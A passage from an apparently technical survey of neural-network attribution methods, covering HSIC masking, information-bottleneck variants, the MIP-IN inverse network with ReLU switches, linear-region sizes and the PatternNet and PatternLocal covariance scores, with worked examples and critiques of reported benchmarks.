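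*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) replaces mutual information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is easier to estimate from samples. Both measure how far the joint distribution of two variables is from the one they would have if they were independent. HSIC does this with kernels, which are functions that score the similarity of two values. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

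The method divides an image into a 7×7 grid and generates random masks that keep each of the 49 patches with probability ½ and turn the rest black. For the kernel that Novello and colleagues use, the score of a patch is

HSIC = ¼ (S_same − S_different).

S_same is the average similarity between the outputs for two random masks that treat the patch alike, and S_different is the average for two masks that treat it differently. If the patch has no effect, the two averages are equal and the score is zero.

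The resulting score is local, because every perturbed image comes from the same original. But the neighbourhood is wide, since on average half of the image is black. The score also depends on the value used to hide features. Suppose that hiding a feature in the selector network sets it to 0. At the input (0, 0, 1), hiding X₁ or X₂ changes nothing, so both score zero, even though changing X₁ to 1 would switch the network to the other branch and change the output. Similarly, a black object in a photograph can't score highly if the method hides it by making it black.

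Novello and colleagues compared HSIC with RISE, which also uses random masks, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. On ResNet-50, HSIC had a better deletion score (0.105 against 0.114) but a worse insertion score (0.481 against 0.554). They suggest that sharply focused heatmaps score better on deletion and more diffuse ones score better on insertion. If so, part of the difference comes from the shape of the heatmaps rather than from how faithfully they describe the network. HSIC took 1.7 seconds per image and RISE took 8.4.

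HSIC can also score pairs of patches. The interaction between two patches is the HSIC of the pair minus the HSIC of each patch alone. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. Novello and colleagues selected their examples for illustration, since many images show no strong interactions. Scoring patches only one at a time would miss these interactions, just as the marginal score misses X₁ in the selector network.

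### Bottleneck methods in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers applied the bottleneck to other kinds of data and revised its use of noise. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) adapts it to video. Much of the other work concerns CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into vectors and measures how well an image matches a text by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. M2IB, a 2023 adaptation, fits a bottleneck to each image–text pair.

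Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, object that the fitted explanations vary from run to run, depend heavily on β and can't be negative. For an image of a dog and a cat, for example, M2IB highlights the cat's face even when the text is about the dog. Their alternative multiplies all the activations z in a layer by the same number λ, adds noise, and then lets the noise shrink to zero. The score of an activation is

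∫₀¹ z × (slope of the match with respect to that activation at λz) dλ.

This has no random component and no β, and it can be negative. It is Integrated Gradients applied to a hidden layer with a zero baseline. Zhu and colleagues replace I(Y;Z) with the cosine match, and their bound on the information that passes through the layer grows without limit as the noise goes to zero. The method therefore no longer measures information, so it avoids the problems of doing so.

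On ImageNet, keeping only the highest-scoring parts of the image lowered CLIP's confidence by 0.90 with the new method and 1.16 with M2IB. For text, confidence fell by 0.42 and 2.60, respectively. The new method was also about three times as fast as M2IB. However, its straight path from zero has a known weakness. Murphy and Shrestha moved a bump in a two-dimensional function around a circle while explaining the output at a fixed, distant point. The Integrated Gradients scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the reference to that point. Their own method, which averages over noise along the way, showed the same effect, but more weakly.

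Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, raises a more basic objection to every bottleneck added to a trained network. Such a bottleneck tests the network under perturbations that were absent from its training, so the explanation may not reflect the network's normal behaviour. Murphy instead trained small vision transformers with the bottlenecks already in place. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and passes information between them through components called attention heads. Each of the 36 heads had its own bottleneck, and training penalised the total information the heads sent.

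Without any communication between patches, the network classified 69.2% of images from 100 ImageNet classes correctly, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary vision transformer. Sending about one nat for every ten patches raised accuracy by one to two percentage points. For a single image, the method can show how much information the heads send to each patch. This amount is again one term of an average, but noise is now part of the network's normal operation. The drawback is that the method explains a network built for the purpose, and even the least restricted version of that network was about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary transformer.

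In *TIB*, Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026) varied the amount of noise from one input to the next. They addressed image–text pairs that don't match, which are common in data collected from the web. They argue that an objective that treats all pairs as equally reliable rewards a bottleneck for preserving accidental associations in mismatched pairs as well as real ones in matched pairs. Their method learns a noise variance for each pair. A high variance reduces the pressure to explain the match and adds more noise to the features that the mask suppresses.

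The argument about averages applies only loosely to the implementation. Huang and colleagues fit the bottleneck to each pair, as Schulz and colleagues do, so mismatched pairs elsewhere in the data can hardly distort the mask. The learned variance can still help by weakening the explanation when the pair being explained doesn't match. In their tests, the variance was consistently higher for mismatched pairs.

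They measured how well each heatmap overlapped with the correct region of the image, as a percentage of the two areas combined. Selective captions and altered captions are two kinds of deliberate mismatch:

| Caption | TIB | M2IB | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 16.3 | 14.2 | 12.0 |
| Selective | 14.2 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Altered | 11.8 | 8.7 | 7.1 |

TIB did best in every case, including on matching captions, so its advantage doesn't come only from detecting mismatches. All the overlaps are low, and Zhu and colleagues' method did worse than M2IB here even though its confidence scores were better.

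Varying the noise also weakens the theory. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of noise can itself carry information about the input, so adding more noise no longer guarantees that less information gets through. Trained explainers have a similar problem with encoding.

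## Inverting the network and using its ReLU switches

MIP-IN (Mutual Information Preserving Inverse Network), the method of Deng and colleagues, runs a network backwards to reconstruct as much of the input as it can from the output. Bottleneck methods instead add noise to the network and measure what gets through. MIP-IN's reconstruction, called the source signal, shows which pixels the output contains information about. The global version uses only the output, while the local version also uses the activation switches, which record whether each ReLU unit is on or off for the given input.

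### From mutual information to least squares

The source signal S is computed from the output Y, and processing Y cannot add information about the input X, so I(X;S) is at most I(X;Y). Deng and colleagues look for the signal that preserves as much of I(X;Y) as possible. Mutual information is hard to calculate for images, so they turn to Fano's inequality, which links uncertainty to errors of reconstruction. If there are N possible inputs, and a reconstruction based on S is wrong with probability P, then

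H(X|S) ≤ H(P) + P log₂(N − 1),

where H(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability P. A low error rate therefore guarantees that little uncertainty about the input remains.

Deng and colleagues then replace the error rate with the squared difference between the input and the source signal. They train the inverse one layer at a time, starting from the output. The first step reconstructs the activations of the last hidden layer, the next uses those to reconstruct the layer below, and so on down to the pixels.

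Fano's inequality gives a weak lower bound on mutual information when the output contains only a small part of the input. The selector network has eight equally likely inputs, and each output value leaves four of them possible, so the best guess is wrong three times in four. The inequality then limits the remaining uncertainty to 2.92 of the original 3 bits, which guarantees only 0.08 bits of mutual information, though the true value is 1 bit. For a photograph reconstructed from a few logits, the chance of getting every pixel right is practically zero, so the lower bound is also close to zero.

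If a feature X is Gaussian with variance σ² and the mean squared error of its reconstruction S is e, then S carries at least ½ log₂(σ²/e) bits about X. An error of σ²/4 therefore guarantees at least 1 bit. A large error doesn't imply that S carries little information, though. If S = −X, we can recover X exactly by changing the sign, but the mean squared error is 4σ².

### What the squared error selects

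Any invertible recoding of the output preserves all its information about the input. Mutual information alone therefore cannot determine which features the source signal should highlight. These three signals for the selector network carry the same information:

| Source signal | Information about the input (bits) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (Y, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 1 − Y) | 1 | 1.75 |
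| The average input for the given Y | 1 | 0.625 |

The first signal places all the information in X₁, and the second places it all in X₃. The squared error rules out both, because the average input given the output always minimizes it. For the selector network, this average is (½, ¾, ¾) when the output is 1 and (½, ¼, ¼) when it is 0. X₁ has the same value in both cases, so it appears irrelevant, as it does in the marginal score.

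The average is the same for every input with the same output, so an employee approved because of low debts and a self-employed applicant approved because of steady income would receive identical explanations. As expected, the global maps that Deng and colleagues show barely differ between images of the same class, because a classifier gives similar outputs to images it confidently places in one class and the global inverse depends only on the output.

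Inverting the network layer by layer can give a different answer from averaging the inputs directly. The steps combine exactly for linear layers. With a nonlinear inverse, averaging a layer's possible reconstructions generally gives a different result from applying the inverse to its average activations, so errors can build up between the output and the pixels.

### One linear layer

If the network is a single linear layer with one logit y, and the inverse is also linear, the source signal for pixel i is its mean plus aᵢ times the logit's deviation from its own mean, where

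aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, y) / Var(y).

Every image then has the same pattern of scores, scaled by its logit. The scores can be positive or negative, which mutual information cannot.

Covariance can also rank features differently from mutual information. Suppose two Gaussian features have correlations with the logit of 0.5 and 0.8, and standard deviations of 4 and 1. Their covariances with the logit are in the ratio 2 to 0.8, so the first feature scores higher, but the second has more mutual information with the logit (0.74 bits, compared with 0.21). Dividing each feature by its standard deviation would remove the disagreement in this case, but covariance would still miss any nonlinear dependence.

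Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, had already reached this formula without using mutual information. They divide an input into a signal, which varies with the output, and a distractor, which the network has to cancel. In their example, the first feature is the signal plus the distractor and the second is the distractor alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the correct weights are 1 and −1. The weights make the features look equally important, but the covariance formula gives scores of 1 and 0. The same formula was already common in brain imaging, where a sensor may record only noise that a model subtracts from other sensors.

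Statisticians call the second feature a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction without being associated with what the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that methods which credit suppressors are hard to use for checking a model against expert knowledge, since an expert would not expect such a feature to matter. However, the network does use the suppressor, and changing only its value would change the output. Like the marginal score, the covariance measures association rather than use, so here it misses a feature that the network relies on.

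Kindermans and colleagues found that a single covariance pattern for each unit was not enough for deep networks. A ReLU unit outputs zero when it is off, so its weights only have to cancel the distractors that occur when it is on. Their method, PatternNet, therefore estimates one pattern from the inputs that turn a unit on and another from those that turn it off. In a degradation test on VGG-16 that removed the highest-scoring patches first, heatmaps based on the single pattern did better than only a random order. Removing patches in the order given by the two-pattern version reduced the network's confidence fastest, by a large margin. The split is a coarse form of regional explanation, since each pattern comes from only part of the data.

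### Switching off inactive units

To obtain a local score, Deng and colleagues need information about the input's neighbourhood. They consider it too slow to train a new inverse on the neighbours of each input, so they reuse the inverse trained on the whole data set. As they run it, at each hidden layer they set to zero the reconstructed value of every unit that is off for the current input, then continue towards the pixels.

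The selector network shows what this accomplishes. Its output is the sum of two ReLU units, A for the branch that copies X₂ and B for the branch that copies X₃. When the output is 1, each unit is responsible half the time, so the inverse reconstructs both as ½. For the input (1, 1, 0), only A is on, and the local step sets B to zero. A least-squares inverse of the first layer then gives the following changes from its reconstruction when both units are off:

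| Inverse | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Global, with inactive units set to zero | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Trained only on inputs with X₁ = 1, change from output 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing B clearly improves the scores. X₁ now has a positive score, and X₃ has the lowest score instead of sharing the highest. But X₃ should get no credit on this branch. It still gets some because the inverse learned what accompanies A from all eight inputs, and X₃ is 1 in half of the cases where A is on and in a quarter of the cases where both units are off. The switches select which learned patterns to combine, but each pattern is still an average over the data.

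The method also cannot explain inputs with an output of 0. Both units are off for all of them, so the local step removes everything and every feature scores zero. A refused loan applicant would get an empty explanation, even if low debts would have changed the decision. This is unlikely in large networks, which have many units and usually a separate logit for each class, but the local map still omits evidence that keeps a unit off.

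The procedure also does not calculate mutual information over only the inputs that share the same switches. In the selector network, those inputs are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and both have an output of 1. A constant output has no mutual information with any feature, so all three local scores would be zero. MIP-IN gives positive scores because its patterns still come from the rest of the data.

### How far the switches stay fixed

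The switches describe a neighbourhood only as far as they stay the same. A ReLU unit changes when its pre-activation, the weighted sum before the ReLU, crosses zero. Moving the activations of the layer below by a distance r changes this sum by at most r times the norm of the unit's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). A unit with a pre-activation of −0.5 and a weight norm of 2 therefore stays off for any movement shorter than

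0.5 / 2 = 0.25.

This distance is measured in the layer below. If the earlier layers can stretch a change in the input by a factor of up to 5, the guaranteed distance in the input is 0.05. All the switches stay fixed as long as the input moves less than the smallest such input distance among the network's units.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give the corresponding formula for the input. They divide each unit's absolute pre-activation by the norm of its gradient with respect to the input, and the smallest result is the distance to the nearest boundary of the linear region. They measured this distance at 10,000 points for fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. The average stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units, or between 0.002 and 0.008 for a network with 192 hidden units. If pixel values run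 from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel from black to white moves the image by a distance of 1, more than a hundred times as far.

Distances for individual points varied around the average by many orders of magnitude. Hanin and Rolnick also counted the regions in a flat slice through three digit images and found about 40,000 for a network of this size. Large image classifiers have millions of ReLU units, so the same rule would make their regions much smaller still, though this extrapolates from experiments on small networks. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) describes theoretical support for the general pattern, with the distance bounded above and below by constants divided by the number of units.

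A user can check a particular neighbourhood instead of relying on averages. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) counts the units whose switches might change within a ball around an input. With C such units, the ball meets at most 2^C regions, so ten units allow up to 1,024. If there are no such units, the network is linear throughout the ball.

Like a gradient, MIP-IN's local map can change abruptly at a ReLU boundary where the prediction barely changes. The inverse reconstructs a value for each unit from the output, and this value may be large even when the unit's actual activation is close to zero. A tiny change in the image can then turn the unit off and remove the whole reconstructed value from the map.

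### What the switches reveal about the input

Deng and colleagues want the source signal to be minimal, meaning that it contains no information about the input beyond what the output contains. The global version meets this requirement because it receives only the output. The local version also receives the switches, M, which come from the input. Its information about the input is therefore bounded by I(X;Y,M) instead of I(X;Y), and the argument for minimality no longer applies.

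In the selector network, the output carries 1 bit of information about the input. The switches have three patterns, A on, B on and both off, with probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½. Each pattern gives a different local signal, so the signal carries 1.5 bits. The extra half bit identifies the active branch when the output is 1, which a local explanation needs. In a deep network, though, the switches can also encode details of the image unrelated to the prediction.

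*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (2021) treats the complete on–off pattern of a ReLU network's switches as a code that indexes each input by its linear region. With regions as small as those Hanin and Rolnick measured, very few images are likely to share a code.

Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, studied several methods that send a signal from a chosen unit back to the pixels, using the ReLU switches, the pooling switches or both. A pooling switch records which position in a small area had the highest activation. For a deep layer of the classifier AlexNet, the resulting image depended mostly on the switches. It barely changed when the signal started from a random unit, or a random mixture of all units, instead of the most active one.

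They also trained inverse networks with different combinations of pooling and ReLU switches. Adding the ReLU switches to the pooling switches reduced the reconstruction error by 15%. Pooling switches alone gave an error 36% lower than ReLU switches alone, so the positions of the strongest activations were more useful for recovering the image than the ReLU switches.

Pooling switches alone can be enough to reconstruct a recognisable image. In *Tunnel Effect in CNNs*, de La Roche Saint Andre, Rieger and colleagues trained a decoder that received only the switch positions from three pooling layers, and no activations. When the networks supplying the switches had random weights, the typical error of the reconstructions ranged from 0.146 for the smallest network to 0.072 for the largest, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Training the networks to classify images first usually made the reconstructions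 slightly worse, so a sharp reconstruction does not show that a network has learned anything. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) reports a similar effect for DeconvNet, one of the methods that Mahendran and Vedaldi examined. In a network with random weights, DeconvNet's images looked like noise until the researchers added a pooling layer, which made them recognisable.

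These experiments concern other ways of running a network backwards, and MIP-IN trains its inverse instead of reusing the forward weights. But they are still a good reason not to judge MIP-IN's local maps by their sharpness. A better test is to keep the switches fixed and change the output. If the map stays the same, the switches are producing it.

### The results for MIP-IN

Computing the map for a different class on the same image comes close to this control, because the image and its switches stay the same. Deng and colleagues found that MIP-IN's maps change with the class. This is the best evidence that the output still influences the local map, and it distinguishes MIP-IN from the methods whose pictures hardly depended on the chosen unit. The test does not measure how much of each map comes from the output and how much from the switches.

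Deng and colleagues also report reconstruction errors of 10.1%, 16.5% and 21.1%. These are low, but they don't measure the percentage of information lost, because a signal can lose no information and still have a large error, as S = −X does. Information from the switches can also lower the error even if the inverse uses the output no better, so a test of the derivation needs the error with and without the switches.

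The bounding-box measure is the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fall inside a box drawn around the object. On more than 5,000 images, MIP-IN scored 0.648 with the VGG-19 classifier and 0.662 with ResNet-50. The masks that Schulz and colleagues fitted to single images scored 0.620 with ResNet-50, which might suggest that MIP-IN is better at locating objects.

However, the two papers' scores are not comparable. SmoothGrad on ResNet-50 scores 0.541 in the comparison by Deng and colleagues and 0.439 in the one by Schulz and colleagues. That difference of 0.102 is more than twice the gap between MIP-IN and the fitted masks. The choice of images could explain it, because larger boxes raise the scores of every method, even a random ranking, and Schulz and colleagues left out images with large boxes. SmoothGrad's settings, such as the amount of noise, could also differ. Ranking MIP-IN against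 the fitted masks would require testing both on the same images.

A high bounding-box score is also weak evidence that an explanation is local. Objects in photographs are often near the centre, so one fixed map for a whole class could score reasonably well. Only one figure directly compares global and local maps. In it, the global maps look alike within a class and the local maps follow the individual images. The method's design would produce this pattern whether or not the additional detail mattered to the prediction. Testing the method on a function with a known switch, such as those Amoukou and Brunel used, would be more informative.

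### Recomputing the score on an input's neighbours

The approach that Deng and colleagues considered too slow is practical with a simpler inverse. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, calculate the covariance score separately for each input. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

1. Fit a local linear model to the network around the input, for example with LIME.
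2. Apply this linear model to the training data, giving nearby data points more weight.
3. For each feature, divide its weighted covariance with the linear model's output by the weighted variance of that output, plus a small constant for stability.

The last step uses the formula for one linear layer, with a neighbourhood distribution in place of the data distribution. It doesn't require a trained inverse or activation switches.

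Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with a function of three features. The class is the sign of the product of two independent signals, s₁ and s₂. The network receives x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is interference, so x₃ is a suppressor. In a simulation with 2,500 points, LIME, SHAP and the gradient gave x₃ substantial scores, while PatternLocal gave it scores close to zero.

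They also give a proof that the score of x₃ is exactly zero, but it uses the covariances of the whole population, which apply only if the neighbourhood is unlimited. In a narrow neighbourhood, weighting by distance removes most of the correlation between the features. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d are standard Gaussians and the input has s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2. The slopes of the product s₁s₂ with respect to the three features are then 2, 1 and −1. With Gaussian weights and no stabilising constant, the scores are as follows, scaled so that x₁ always scores 2:

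| Neighbourhood width | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.27 | −0.36 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 | −0.65 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.01 | −0.98 |

As the neighbourhood shrinks, the scores move back towards the slopes and the suppressor gets credit again. Removing that credit requires a neighbourhood wide enough to show how the features vary together, but a neighbourhood that wide may include inputs for which the network behaves differently.

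The larger tests used XAI-TRIS, a set of 40,000 artificial images in which shapes like Tetris pieces determine the class. Smoothing the background noise makes neighbouring pixels correlated, which turns some background pixels into suppressors. Gjølbye and colleagues compared each heatmap with the true positions of the shapes. PatternLocal did much better than the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and also when the shapes moved and rotated. But when the shapes moved and rotated over smoothed noise, two simple edge detectors matched or beat PatternLocal. The shapes have sharp edges, so the detectors could find them without using the network.

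The researchers chose every method's settings by comparing its heatmaps with the correct ones on separate validation images. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but someone explaining a real network has no correct heatmaps to use when choosing the neighbourhood's width.

Gjølbye and colleagues also note that PatternNet, the earlier method closest to MIP-IN, had shown weaknesses on this benchmark. Splitting the data by each unit's switch, as PatternNet does, was therefore not enough to handle suppressors in nonlinear tasks. PatternLocal needs enough training data near each input, with features that mean the same thing from one example to the next. Brain scans in a standard position meet this condition fairly well. In ordinary photographs, the same pixel may show an animal's eye in one image and the sky in another, so its covariance with the prediction has no clear meaning.
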